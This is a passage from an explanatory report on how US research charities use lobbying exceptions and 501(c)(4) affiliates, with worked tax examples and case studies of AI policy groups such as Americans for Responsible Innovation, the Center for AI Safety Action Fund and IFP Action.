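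The charity could also draft the rule itself. In another of the regulation's examples, a state passes a law requiring day care providers to have licenses, and a week later an organization sends the responsible agency detailed proposed rules, which does not count as lobbying. An organization may even ask a member of Congress to write to an agency about a proposed regulation. But Kindell and Reilly point out that asking an agency to support or oppose a bill does count as lobbying. Giving an agency a proposed budget to submit to the legislature generally counts too.

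A charity may also discuss broad social and economic problems with anyone, including legislators considering a bill on the same subject. An analyst could tell senators whose committee was considering the testing bill that AI developers' own tests miss dangerous abilities. The analyst could not discuss the bill's merits or urge anyone to contact a legislator about it.

Technical advice is exempt if a committee or another governmental body requests it in writing. A request from one legislator's office is not enough. In an example from the regulation, a senator's staff member reads a group's editorial and writes to ask for more information. The group's reply is direct lobbying unless another exception covers it. Political Law Briefing adds that the request should be unsolicited. The aide's telephone call about the testing bill would not protect the analysts who drafted the amendment, but a letter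 from the committee asking for technical help with the text might.

Under the self-defense exception, a charity may lobby on decisions that could affect its own existence, powers, tax-exempt status or ability to receive deductible gifts, and may propose legislation on those subjects. An AI charity could use this exception to oppose a bill that ended deductions for gifts to think tanks, but it couldn't normally use it for a bill on AI testing, however important testing was to its mission.

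### The nonpartisan analysis exception

The exception for research covers "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". The court in *Haswell* explained that such work is about issues and must fairly set out both sides. "Nonpartisan" here does not refer to political parties. The Treasury uses the same standard to decide whether a group that promotes a viewpoint can still be educational, a question the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations* covers. Unsupported opinion does not qualify, but an analysis may take a position if it includes "a sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion.

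In one of the regulation's examples, an organization studies the advantages and disadvantages of using pesticides and of controlling them. It concludes that the disadvantages of using them are greater and that prompt legislation is needed, but the study doesn't count as lobbying. In another example, a study endorses a pending Senate bill as a "much needed remedy" and names undecided senators on the committee. This study doesn't count as lobbying either, because it presents the facts fully and doesn't tell readers to contact those senators.

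A report can reach a firm conclusion and still qualify for the exception if it gives readers enough information to disagree. The testing report qualifies if it seriously discusses the cost of outside testing, the chance that tests miss dangerous abilities and the case for voluntary standards. The charity can then send it to senators without using any of its lobbying allowance.

A charity can lose this protection through the report's content, wording or distribution. In one of the pesticide examples, a "fact sheet" does not qualify because it reports the experiments that support its conclusion and omits those that cast doubt on it. A report also loses protection if it directly calls on readers to act. If the study that named undecided senators had also told readers to write to them, the whole study would have lost its protection. Identifying legislators is the only form of encouragement that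 the exception allows.

A charity may not limit distribution of its study to people who are interested solely in one side of the issue, or direct it toward them. The regulation describes a pair of television programs, one for restricting pesticides and one against. Together they are balanced, and they qualify if they run in comparable time slots, but not if the program in favor runs at 8:00 on a Thursday evening and the program against runs at 7:00 on a Sunday morning. A series of publications can also qualify as a whole even if one part is one-sided. But if the charity times the release of that part to influence a particular bill, the cost of that part counts as lobbying spending.

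Suppose the AI charity keeps its testing report off its website and emails it only to committee members who already support the bill. The exception no longer applies, and each email meets the conditions for direct lobbying. Because preparation costs count too, the full $120,000 could count against the charity's $300,000 allowance.

The answer is less clear if the charity publishes the report widely and then sends extra copies to the bill's supporters. The distribution as a whole is not limited to one side, but the extra copies are arguably directed toward that side. Sending the report to the whole committee avoids the problem and costs almost nothing. A mailing to one party's members is risky mainly if they have all made up their minds. A cover note asking a senator to vote for the bill is direct lobbying regardless of who receives the report, because a short request is not analysis.

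### When an affiliate campaigns with the report

A report that was not lobbying when a charity published it can later become grassroots lobbying, and the charity's spending on it may then count against its grassroots limit. This rule on subsequent use matters most for paired organizations, because a 501(c)(4) affiliate may want to build a campaign around its sister charity's research.

The rule covers only material that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. If the testing report took no position on any bill or proposal, the affiliate could mail it to voters nationwide without triggering the rule. The rule also never treats research as direct lobbying. If the charity's staff later took the published report to a senator and asked for a vote, the cost of the meeting would count as lobbying, but this rule would not add the cost of the research.

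If material does take a view and someone later distributes it with a direct call to action, the cost of preparing and distributing it becomes grassroots spending, unless the charity's primary purpose in preparing it was something other than lobbying. Only costs the charity paid less than six months before the first such use can count.

A charity can satisfy the primary-purpose test by making a substantial distribution of the material without a call to action, before or during the campaign. For nonpartisan analysis, the way similar studies are normally distributed is an important guide to what counts as substantial. One-sided material must be distributed at least as widely without a call to action as it is for lobbying. A balanced report might therefore pass the test if it went to a few hundred universities and newspapers, even if the affiliate later emailed it to 200,000 people with a call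 to action. A one-sided report would also have to reach about 200,000 people without one.

This safe harbor can protect a report that a charity wrote for a lobbying campaign. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization spends $5,000 on a balanced report about illegal drugs, primarily for use in lobbying. It keeps copies at its office but does not actively distribute them, then mails the report to 10,000 people and asks them to contact legislators. The cost of the report counts as grassroots lobbying. In the next example, the organization sends the report to universities and newspapers and advertises it in a newsletter before the mailing. The regulation then treats the report's primary purpose as something other than lobbying, and only the mailing costs count.

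If the ordinary distribution is not substantial, the IRS has to weigh all the circumstances. If an unrelated organization ran the campaign that used the report, the IRS needs clear and convincing evidence that the charity prepared the report for lobbying, including evidence that the two groups cooperated or colluded. According to eCFR, this higher standard applies only to unrelated organizations, so it doesn't protect a charity whose own affiliate uses the report.

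Suppose the AI charity paid $30,000 of the report's cost in February and March and the other $90,000 between April and June. On October 1, its affiliate emails the report to 200,000 supporters and asks them to call their senators. None of the $120,000 would count as lobbying if the charity had already sent the report to universities, newspapers and every office on the committee, as similar institutes do.

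If the charity had barely distributed the report, an examiner could decide the charity had prepared it mainly for the campaign. The $30,000 would still not count because the charity paid it more than six months before October 1. The other $90,000 would count as grassroots spending. That is $15,000 over the charity's limit, so the charity would owe $3,750 in tax. If the affiliate had waited until January 1, none of the cost would have counted.

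The 1990 example of poor distribution involves paper copies in an office, so an examiner might view a report that anyone could download more favorably. The examples also involve groups that mailed out whole reports, so if the affiliate only quoted a sentence from the testing report next to its call to action, the charity would have a good argument that the report itself had not become part of the appeal.

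### Charities without the 501(h) election

The testing report is riskier for a charity that has not made the election. Such a charity falls under the substantial part test, which does not use the newer definitions, according to the IRS's *Application of the expenditure test to expenditures to influence legislation*. Kindell and Reilly write that research by these charities is protected if it is available to the public and does not advocate adopting or rejecting legislation. They cite a 1970 ruling on an organization that studied a metropolitan region's problems. Some of its plans could take effect only through legislation, but it kept its charity status partly because it never recommended legislation.

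By that standard, the sentence urging Congress to pass the testing bill could make the report lobbying, even if the report fully describes the other side. Testifying at a committee's official request would still not count as lobbying. Laura Chisolm, a scholar of nonprofit law, predicted in 1994 that the IRS would come to judge all charities by the 1990 definitions, but those definitions still formally apply only to charities that have made the election.

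### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The tax rules limit how much lobbying a charity can do, while the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people and organizations that lobby the federal government to register and report their lobbying. The Act's definition of lobbying is broader than the tax definition in some ways and narrower in others, so a charity's work can count as lobbying under one law but not the other.

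The main difference concerns the executive branch. Under govinfo's *Title 2—The Congress*, a "lobbying contact" can be a communication about legislation, a regulation, an executive order, a federal contract or almost any other government policy. The officials covered include the president, White House staff, department heads, generals and admirals, and many political appointees. If the AI charity's director met privately with the commerce secretary to argue for stricter testing rules, the meeting would be a lobbying contact under the Act but not lobbying for tax purposes.

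The Act exempts publications available to the public, testimony to congressional committees and written comments in public proceedings. It also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, even if the request was spoken. The aide's telephone call about the testing bill might therefore help the charity under the Act, although it gave the charity no protection under the tax rules.

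| Use of the testing report | Tax rules, for a charity with the 501(h) election | Lobbying Disclosure Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published openly | Not lobbying | Not a contact |
| Sent only to the bill's supporters on the committee, and not published | Direct lobbying | Contact |
| Turned into bill text for a senator's aide | Direct lobbying | Contact, unless it answers a request for specific information |
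| Sent out in an affiliate's public campaign | May become grassroots lobbying | Not a contact |
| Filed as a public comment on an agency's rule | Not lobbying | Not a contact |
| Used in a private meeting with a cabinet secretary about the rule | Not lobbying | Contact |

Making a contact does not by itself require anyone to register. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one contact for an employer or client and spends at least 20 percent of their time working for that employer or client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Research counts as a lobbying activity if the person doing it intends at the time to use it in contacts. An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying activities in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500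 in income from a client. Both amounts will next be adjusted for inflation in 2029.

A think tank can meet many officials without reaching these thresholds. The House guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for a client. One makes contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client. An AI institute could divide its meetings among five analysts who each spent 15 percent of their time on lobbying, and none of them would be a lobbyist under the Act. Separate legal entities generally assess their own activities, so an affiliate may have to register even when its sister charity does not.

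Even the amounts that registered charities report are hard to compare. A charity may report either the lobbying total it calculates for the IRS, which includes state and grassroots lobbying, or a total under the Act, which excludes both. Political Law Briefing suggests that charities worried about reporting large sums consider keeping records for both totals, since the Act's is likely to be lower.

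### The claim "we do not lobby"

A charity with the 501(h) election could do all of the following in a single year and truthfully report no lobbying to the IRS, if it followed the conditions for each exception. It could publish a study endorsing a testing bill, give the study to every member of the committee considering the bill, and answer the committee's written questions about the bill's text. It could also send an agency a complete draft of a testing rule and persuade the White House to issue an executive order.

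Manny calls using these exceptions "free" lobbying, and argues that a well-advised charity can affect policy this way without using up its lobbying allowance. Advisers to nonprofits openly recommend it. Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018) describes the research exception as a great way for nonprofits to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses".

A research group's statement that it does not lobby is therefore weak evidence that it is neutral. A group has to meet the standard for nonpartisan analysis, which includes presenting the facts against its own position, only to exempt work that would otherwise count as lobbying. So it can post a one-sided case for a bill on its website, leave out any call to action and report no lobbying. Another group that reports $15,000 in lobbying for drafting an amendment may have written a more balanced study.

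## How do a charity and its lobbying affiliate share people, money and a name?

A charity and its lobbying affiliate may have the same directors, staff and office, and nearly the same name. But they must be separate legal entities with separate accounts and records, and the affiliate must pay its share of common costs. If it doesn't, the charity is paying for the affiliate's lobbying and must count that money against its own lobbying limit.

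### The constitutional basis

Taxation With Representation, the group that lost *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* in 1983, took over the work of two earlier organizations, a charity that published a journal and brought lawsuits and a 501(c)(4) that lobbied. The group was therefore already familiar with the two-organization structure that the U.S. Supreme Court suggested.

The group feared that the IRS would impose so many requirements that it would be impossible for a charity to have a lobbying affiliate. Justice William Rehnquist answered in a footnote that the IRS apparently required only separate incorporation and records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying, which he did not consider unduly burdensome.

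Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by two colleagues, wrote separately that the outcome depended on a charity's ability to lobby through an affiliate. A charity that lobbies too much loses its tax benefits for all its work, including work unrelated to legislation. Blackmun thought this penalty would violate the First Amendment if it stood alone, but was acceptable because the charity could still express its views on legislation through an affiliate. If the IRS tried to limit a charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying, he wrote, the constitutional problems would be "insurmountable", because allowing someone else to speak doesn't make up for restricting the charity's own speech.

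Blackmun's argument protects the affiliate because the affiliate speaks for the charity. This is awkward for a charity that wants to appear neutral, since it would want readers to believe that the affiliate speaks only for itself.

A year later, in *FCC v. League of Women Voters*, the Court struck down a law that barred public broadcasters from editorializing if they took federal money. Under that law, even a station that got only 1 percent of its budget from the government could not editorialize with private funds or through an affiliate. The Court contrasted this with charities, which can lobby through an affiliate. Justice Antonin Scalia later called the affiliate "entirely nonessential" to the holding in *Regan*, but the disagreement has had little practical effect because the IRS accepts lobbying affiliates.

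### What the law requires and what it permits

The clearest statement of the IRS's position is in a training text for its staff from 2000. According to Thomas and Kindell, in *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*, the IRS will treat a charity's 501(c)(4) affiliate as separate under four conditions:

- the affiliate is a separate organization
- it keeps its own records and bank accounts
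- the two organizations divide the time of any paid directors, officers or employees they share, according to the work those people do for each
- they reasonably divide the cost of other goods, services and facilities they share.

If a charity and its affiliate ignore these conditions, the IRS may attribute the affiliate's activities to the charity, especially if the charity has subsidized them. The charity could then be far over its lobbying limit.

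A charity may create and control a 501(c)(4), or vice versa. Despite that control, the IRS generally treats the two as separate unless one corporation is a sham or acts merely as the other's agent, and courts have set narrow conditions for finding such an agency.

Thomas and Kindell give examples of how much overlap the IRS and the courts have accepted. The American Civil Liberties Union and its charity had the same directors and officers. In a 1973 case, a charity that promoted corporate responsibility shared an office and some staff with a taxable company that had a similar name and goals. All four of the company's directors sat on the charity's 16-member board. A federal court still upheld the charity's tax exemption, partly because the two had separate bank accounts and presented themselves as separate organizations.

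The rules on names are also permissive. A 501(c)(4) affiliate may have a name similar to the charity's, and if the affiliate sets up its own PAC, federal election rules require the PAC's name to include the affiliate's. A charity called the Model Testing Institute could therefore have an affiliate called Model Testing Institute Action, whose PAC would campaign under a name that includes the charity's. The charity would break no tax rule as long as it did not pay for or direct the campaigning. But a political committee that the charity's officials set up as private individuals should not use the charity's name, because the name and its goodwill are among the charity's assets.

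### What lawyers advise

Lawyers recommend more separation than the IRS requires, but they also want the charity to keep control of its affiliate. In *Practitioner Perspectives on Using § 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying*, Fei and Gorovitz (2019) draw on their work advising charities and their lobbying affiliates at the law firm Adler & Colvin. They have seen charities worry so much about overlapping boards that the charities lost control of their affiliates and had to form new ones.

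Fei and Gorovitz usually advise that the charity should be able to appoint and remove at least a majority of the affiliate's directors. But most of those on the affiliate's board should not be directors, officers or employees of the charity, so that they can approve a cost-sharing agreement without owing loyalty to both sides. Identical boards are legal, but Fei and Gorovitz advise against them because people lose track of which organization is doing what.

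| | The law requires | The law permits | Fei and Gorovitz advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boards** | A governing body for each organization | Identical members | A majority of the affiliate's directors with no position at the charity |
| **Staff** | A division of paid time between the organizations | Shared executives and employees | Timesheets, and training on which organization is acting |
| **Offices** | A reasonable division of costs | One shared office | Separate telephone numbers and email addresses |
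| **Names** | Two legal entities | Similar names | Separate websites, letterhead and business cards |

Some advisers call their general approach to keeping a charity and its lobbying affiliate apart "maximum feasible separation". It extends to pronouns, so they often have to train clients to be careful with "we" and "our", which an examiner might read as referring to either organization.

When two organizations share a brand, it is hard to avoid describing them as one. Demand Progress, which campaigns on internet policy, consists of a 501(c)(4) called Demand Progress Action and a sister charity called Demand Progress Education Fund. The 501(c)(4)'s website identifies both correctly, but its history of "Demand Progress" since 2010 describes a single group. A casual reader may not try to work out which organization the page belongs to.

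The lawyers recommend separate websites and business cards mainly to protect the charity's tax status, though these may also help outsiders tell the organizations apart. The recommended board structure could hurt a claim of independence. A reporter who learned that the charity could dismiss most of the affiliate's directors would have good reason to hold the charity responsible for the lobbying.

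### Sharing an employee

Suppose an AI charity with a $3 million budget and ten full-time employees has made the 501(h) election, which limits its grassroots lobbying spending to $75,000 a year. Its policy director costs $150,000 a year in salary and benefits and spends 30 percent of working time on the affiliate's campaign to get voters to call their senators about an AI bill.

The affiliate's share of the director's pay is $45,000. The affiliate also owes a share of the charity's overhead, which includes rent and utilities and totals $600,000 a year. The 30 percent of the director's time spent working for the affiliate is 3 percent of all staff time, so the affiliate's share of the overhead is $18,000. In total, it owes the charity $63,000.

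If the affiliate pays the full amount, none of the director's work for it counts as the charity's lobbying, but if it pays nothing, all $63,000 counts. *Expenditures for direct and/or grass roots lobbying communications* (2001), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives an almost identical example in which a charity lends a paid executive to a 501(c)(4) for several weeks to write material urging voters to contact Congress, and receives no reimbursement. The executive's pay, the office space and the clerical help all count as the charity's grassroots spending.

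The AI charity would then have $12,000 of its grassroots allowance left. If it lent a second employee on the same terms, the total would be $126,000, which is $51,000 over the limit, and it would owe $12,750 in tax.

The charity can't avoid this by lending the affiliate an employee who does no lobbying. If the director spent the same hours on the affiliate's bookkeeping and the affiliate paid nothing, the charity would be transferring help to a noncharity for less than its market value. Such a transfer counts as the charity's grassroots spending, up to the amount the affiliate spends on grassroots lobbying. If the affiliate paid $40,000 for help worth $63,000, the transfer would be the remaining $23,000.

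A charity can also subsidize its affiliate in less obvious ways. Thomas and Kindell give the example of letting the affiliate use the charity's mailing list cheaply, which could be worth more to a campaign than a desk and a telephone. If the affiliate takes part in elections, free help from the charity with that work is much more dangerous than free help with lobbying, because a charity may do some lobbying but no campaigning.

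The calculation depends on accurate timesheets, and Fei and Gorovitz report that staff typically resist filling them in. Even accurate timesheets show only how staff divided their time. An analyst might spend the morning writing the charity's report on AI chips and the afternoon using the same knowledge to lobby a senator's aide for the affiliate. The timesheet correctly charges the afternoon to the affiliate, but the aide has still met the report's author as a lobbyist. If the affiliate campaigns with the report, the rule on subsequent use determines whether the report becomes grassroots lobbying, regardless of reimbursement.

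### Grants from the charity to its affiliate

A charity may fund its 501(c)(4) affiliate's research, and it may fund the affiliate's lobbying as long as the money fits within the charity's own lobbying limit. The Court in *Regan* wrote that the charity must not subsidize the 501(c)(4), but its concern was that tax-deductible donations would pay for substantial lobbying.

How a grant is treated depends on its terms. A "controlled grant" pays for a specific project that furthers the charity's purposes and involves no lobbying, and the charity must keep records showing that the affiliate used the money that way. If the AI charity gives its affiliate $100,000 on these terms for a study of chip supply chains, none of it counts as lobbying. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the charity can count what the affiliate spends on the study as its own exempt-purpose spending, which can raise its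 lobbying allowance.

If a charity does not restrict a grant to its lobbying affiliate, the grant counts first as grassroots lobbying, up to the amount the affiliate spent on grassroots lobbying, and then as direct lobbying, up to the amount it spent on that. Only the remainder does not count toward the charity's lobbying limit. In an example from Nonprofit Law Blog's *Lobbying & Grants to Non-501(c)(3) Entities*, a charity gives $50,000 to a group that spends $60,000 on lobbying, of which $55,000 is grassroots, so the whole grant counts as grassroots lobbying.

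This order disadvantages charities because the grassroots limit is lower. The table shows what happens if the AI charity gives its affiliate $100,000 on different terms.

| Terms of the $100,000 grant | Affiliate's lobbying that year | What counts against the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled grant for research | Any amount | Nothing |
| Unrestricted | $60,000 grassroots, $25,000 direct | $60,000 grassroots, $25,000 direct |
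| Unrestricted | $500,000 grassroots | $100,000 grassroots, which is $25,000 over the limit |

An unrestricted grant is also a problem because, according to Fei and Gorovitz, a charity giving money to a noncharity must have a written agreement that names the charitable activities it is paying for, and must check how the recipient spends the money. This applies even if the charity stays within its lobbying allowance.

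A charity can also earmark a grant for lobbying. The grant then counts as grassroots lobbying unless the charity can show that the affiliate spent the money on direct lobbying. Fei and Gorovitz point out that the grant counts against the charity's lobbying allowance in the year the charity makes it, but no law requires the affiliate to spend the money that year. The AI charity could give its affiliate $75,000 a year for four years, and the affiliate could spend all $300,000 on one bill. This may be the most useful feature of the grant rules for a research group that rarely lobbies, because a charity that elects the dollar limit cannot simply carry unused allowance forward.

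A controlled grant can indirectly help the affiliate lobby. If the affiliate had planned to spend $100,000 of its own money on the chip study, the charity's grant frees that money for lobbying. The charity has complied with the rules because it paid only for research, but a critic could fairly say that the grant made more lobbying possible.

### What outsiders can see

Most of the public evidence about a charity and its lobbying affiliate comes from their annual tax returns, filed on Form 990. Both the filing organization and the IRS must make each return available to the public, though donors' names generally stay private (Congressional Research Service, 2010).

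A charity reports its lobbying on Schedule C of its tax return. If it has made the 501(h) election, the schedule shows its total lobbying spending, the grassroots portion and the limits. A 501(c)(4) must use Schedule C to report election campaigning and sometimes membership dues, but Fei and Gorovitz note that it does not have to report its lobbying there. The lobbying affiliate may therefore disclose less about lobbying on its return than the research charity does.

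Schedule R lists a nonprofit's related organizations and certain dealings with them, which can include grants, shared employees and reimbursements. A reader can use it to check whether a charity has charged its affiliate for staff, but not whether the underlying timesheets were accurate. Whether two groups count as related depends largely on control, so groups that share a few directors but have no power over each other's boards may not appear on each other's schedules.

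Some of the missing information is in filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A registered affiliate files a quarterly report with Congress that lists its lobbying spending, the issues it lobbied on and the names of its lobbyists. A reporter can compare those names with the charity's staff page. But the Act's definition of lobbying leaves out grassroots lobbying. An affiliate that spent $1 million on advertisements asking voters to call their senators might not have to label that money as lobbying in any of these federal filings, although its Form 990 would include the money in total expenses.

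Organizations can choose to publish more about their funding. Demand Progress lets readers see who paid for its advocacy by listing its larger donors by year, including the Omidyar Network, which gave $445,000 in 2022.

### The bar on federal grants

The Lobbying Disclosure Act bars 501(c)(4)s that lobby from receiving federal awards, grants or loans. Fei and Gorovitz cite this rule as one reason these organizations struggle to raise money.

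Researchers who want government funding have a strong reason to keep their work in a charity. A single 501(c)(4) that both studied AI testing and lobbied for testing laws could not accept a National Science Foundation grant for its research, even if the study was unrelated to any bill and the group paid for all its lobbying with private money. If it moved the research into a charity, the charity could apply for the grant and the 501(c)(4) could continue lobbying.

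The bar applies to 501(c)(4) organizations, so a charity that lobbies within its limit can still receive federal grants, though it generally cannot spend them on lobbying. This reason for separating does not apply to a group that relies entirely on private donors.

### The *Alliance for Open Society* cases

The Supreme Court has twice considered whether a group can keep its own message distinct by speaking through an affiliate. Both cases concerned a 2003 law that funded work against HIV/AIDS abroad and required recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several American groups wanted to stay neutral because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infection and feared that taking a side would make this harder.

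During the lawsuit, the government offered an alternative that resembled the arrangement in *Regan*. A group could take the money and adopt the policy while an affiliate expressed other views, or the affiliate could take the money instead. The two would need "objective integrity and independence" from each other. Officials would consider whether they had separate personnel, accounts and facilities, and whether signs and other identification distinguished them. This standard was stricter than the IRS's standard for lobbying affiliates, which may share staff and offices.

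In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the Court rejected the offer of an affiliate by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a clearly distinct affiliate would not express the group's own beliefs, and that a group speaking through an affiliate clearly identified with it would be guilty of "evident hypocrisy", because it would be contradicting a policy it had formally adopted. Roberts distinguished *Regan*, where the charity had to refrain from substantial lobbying but did not have to profess any belief.

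The ruling freed the American groups from the requirement, but their foreign affiliates still had to adopt the policy. Many of these affiliates shared their American partners' names, logos and colors. The groups sued again, arguing that audiences would attribute the affiliates' statements to them. The U.S. government (2020) replied that any conflict arising from shared logos resulted from the groups' own choice to affiliate that way.

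The Court agreed with the government by five votes to three in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights and that separate corporations are separate legal units. He added that the American groups had chosen their affiliates and were free to disclaim the policy. He also rejected an exception for affiliates closely identified with an American group, because judges would have no principled way to decide which were close enough to qualify.

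Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that audiences judge who is speaking based on what they perceive, "not on corporate paperwork they will never see". The American groups and their affiliates looked alike, had the same goals and coordinated their messages, so he thought an observer would treat them as one speaker.

These cases are about compelled speech and do not establish how people judge research. Breyer asked what an objective observer would understand, which is a legal standard, not a measurement of what any audience believed. Kavanaugh held that the Constitution did not protect the American groups from confusion that resulted from their own choice of partners. He did not find that audiences would distinguish between the organizations. An AI charity also chooses its affiliate, and it usually agrees with what the affiliate says. If legislators attribute the affiliate's lobbying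 to the charity, the charity can publish a disclaimer or change the name, but neither case gives it a legal remedy.

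## Which AI governance groups pair research with lobbying, and which do not?

At least four US AI policy groups pair a 501(c)(3) charity with a 501(c)(4) organization. Three of the pairs have a substantial public record: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) and IFP Action. Humans First, a conservative populist group, also has both, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many other groups have only one legal entity. For example, RAND is a charity with a large research staff, while ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns against the risk of human extinction.

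ARI lobbies far more than the other two affiliates. It spent about $2.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than twice the most any charity can spend under the 501(h) election. The other two spend so little that a medium-sized charity could probably do the same lobbying within its 501(h) limit.

| | ARI and CRI | Center for AI Safety and Action Fund | IFP and IFP Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **501(c)(3) charity** | CRI | Center for AI Safety | IFP |
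| **501(c)(4) organization** | ARI | Action Fund | IFP Action |
| **Founded** | ARI in 2023, CRI by 2024 | Charity in 2022, Action Fund in 2023 | Charity in 2021, IFP Action in 2022 |
| **Shared leaders** | CRI's account of the pair names no leaders | Dan Hendrycks, as of 2023 | Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney |
| **Latest federal lobbying spending** | About $2.1 million in 2025 | $310,000 or $420,000 in 2025, depending on the source | Under $181,000 in 2024 |
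| **Stated reason for separating** | Tax limits, and reaching different audiences | None on the Action Fund's home page | None in the tax data |

### Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to the group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson became its president and Gastfriend its executive director. ARI, the lobbying group, seems to have come before CRI, which was still waiting for the IRS to approve its charity status when it published its account of the two groups.

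According to the Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, CRI works "exclusively" on issue promotion, policy research and education, and leaves lobbying and political activities to ARI, though the two may share resources.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies and also publishes research, so CRI is not the only one of the two that does research. In August 2026, ARI added three pieces to the "Research & Analysis" section of its home page, *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest*, including *Security Without a Blank Check* and *The Frontier Scenario*. ARI's tax return for 2024, as reproduced by the nonprofit data site Siviq, reports $542,431 spent on policy research and analysis, which was 26 percent of its program spending. The return describes the purpose of this work as to "determine, inform, and advance ARI's policy agenda".

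The division therefore restricts only the charity, CRI, which has committed not to lobby. ARI has made no commitment to leave research to CRI. This breaks no tax rule, since a 501(c)(4) may publish as many studies as it likes. Nor is it stealth advocacy in Pielke's sense, because the studies appear on a page with "advocacy" in its title. But a legislative aide can't tell which of the two organizations produced a report just because it contains research.

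The 2024 return also shows that ARI owed CRI $110,283 at the end of the year, about 4 percent of ARI's spending that year. Such a debt would be expected if CRI, the charity, had paid for shared staff or rent and ARI had not yet reimbursed it. The amount alone does not show what CRI paid for, and the debt would become a problem only if ARI never repaid it.

It is harder to tell whether the same people run ARI and CRI. In 2024, Carson worked ten hours a week for ARI without pay, and Gastfriend worked full time for $260,860 in pay and benefits. ARI's return lists six directors, officers and senior employees, and no pay from a related organization for any of them. CRI therefore probably didn't pay any of them that year, but one of them could still have helped run it without pay.

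ARI takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and says it is "run fully independently of our donors". Its published list of supporters includes the Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and several individuals, among them its founders Carson and Gastfriend. ARI isn't independent of those two, although few people would object to founders funding their own organization. The refusal of corporate money is a more useful assurance than the claim of independence, because an outsider could in principle catch ARI breaking it.

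Donors and commentators may confuse the Center for Responsible Innovation, a charity, with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $3 million over two years for the charity, according to the funder's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*. The EA Forum post reports a $3 million grant to ARI in August 2024 and treats it as a rare example of Open Philanthropy supporting a 501(c)(4). Open Philanthropy may have made two grants of the same size, or the post may have credited ARI with the charity's money.

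ARI has since moved further into work that resembles CRI's. In September 2026 it announced a state policy team that will look for new AI bills in all 50 states and offer expertise to the lawmakers handling them, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*. Carson said the aim was to help legislators "get ahead of industry campaigns". Explaining AI policy to legislators is close to CRI's educational mission, but the ARI staff who do it can also ask for a vote.

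### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. The center's Action Fund started in July 2023. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, which draws on the fund's first tax return, lists Hendrycks as the fund's unpaid president. The fund had two employees that year, took in $718,870 and spent $139,139. It paid its director, Varun Krovi, $80,208.

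Krovi, a former chief of staff in Congress, is the only person listed on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page. The page doesn't mention that Hendrycks, the charity's founder, was the fund's president in 2023. He may have left that post since then, or the page may list only staff. The fund's connection to the charity is still clear from their shared name and web domain.

The fund has lobbied on AI safety more conspicuously than any other affiliate in the three pairs. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, the fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024 with two other advocacy groups. In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside organization that helps develop it and argues for it. The bill, which Nathan Calvin praised in the fund's press release, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but Governor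 Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the same year, the fund gave congressional offices 15 proposals for adding AI safety measures to defense and general funding bills.

Like ARI, the Action Fund has claimed to do research. Its early program description listed AI safety research, policy research, workshops and conferences alongside lobbying. According to the EA Forum post, the fund works closely with the charity's Washington branch.

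The Center for AI Safety Action Fund does not explain on its home page why the Center needed a separate lobbying group. A legal reason is easy to infer, since co-sponsoring a bill is plainly lobbying. There is less reason to think the founders wanted to protect the charity's reputation for neutrality, because they would then probably not have given the lobbying group the charity's name.

### The Institute for Progress and IFP Action

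The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank that promotes faster scientific and economic progress. It lists five main areas of work: how science is organized and funded, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. AI falls mostly under emerging technology. Giving Green, an organization that recommends climate charities, says in its profile *Institute for Progress* (2025) that IFP produces research, gives technical help to federal agencies and holds educational briefings on Capitol Hill.

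IFP and IFP Action are the clearest case of shared leadership among the three pairs. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney are co-chief executives of IFP Action, and each worked there five hours a week without pay in 2024, according to Grantable's *IFP Action*. Watney was also co-chief executive of IFP, the charity, where he worked 40 hours a week and was paid $202,500 in 2023, according to Siviq's *Caleb Watney*. Cause IQ's *Ifp Action* lists IFP Action as a subordinate organization of IFP, with no employees of its own.

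IFP Action's recorded lobbying has been about immigration, not AI. Ridge Path Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026) lists high-skilled labor and visa policy as the subject of the firm's work for IFP Action from March 2026. ProPublica's *Lobbying by IFP Action* records an earlier engagement on visas for science and engineering workers. The affiliate also received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy's lobbying arm for immigration reform. More visas for engineers would affect the AI industry, but a senator's aide reading an IFP paper on AI safety has less reason to connect it with a lobbying campaign than one reading a CRI paper.

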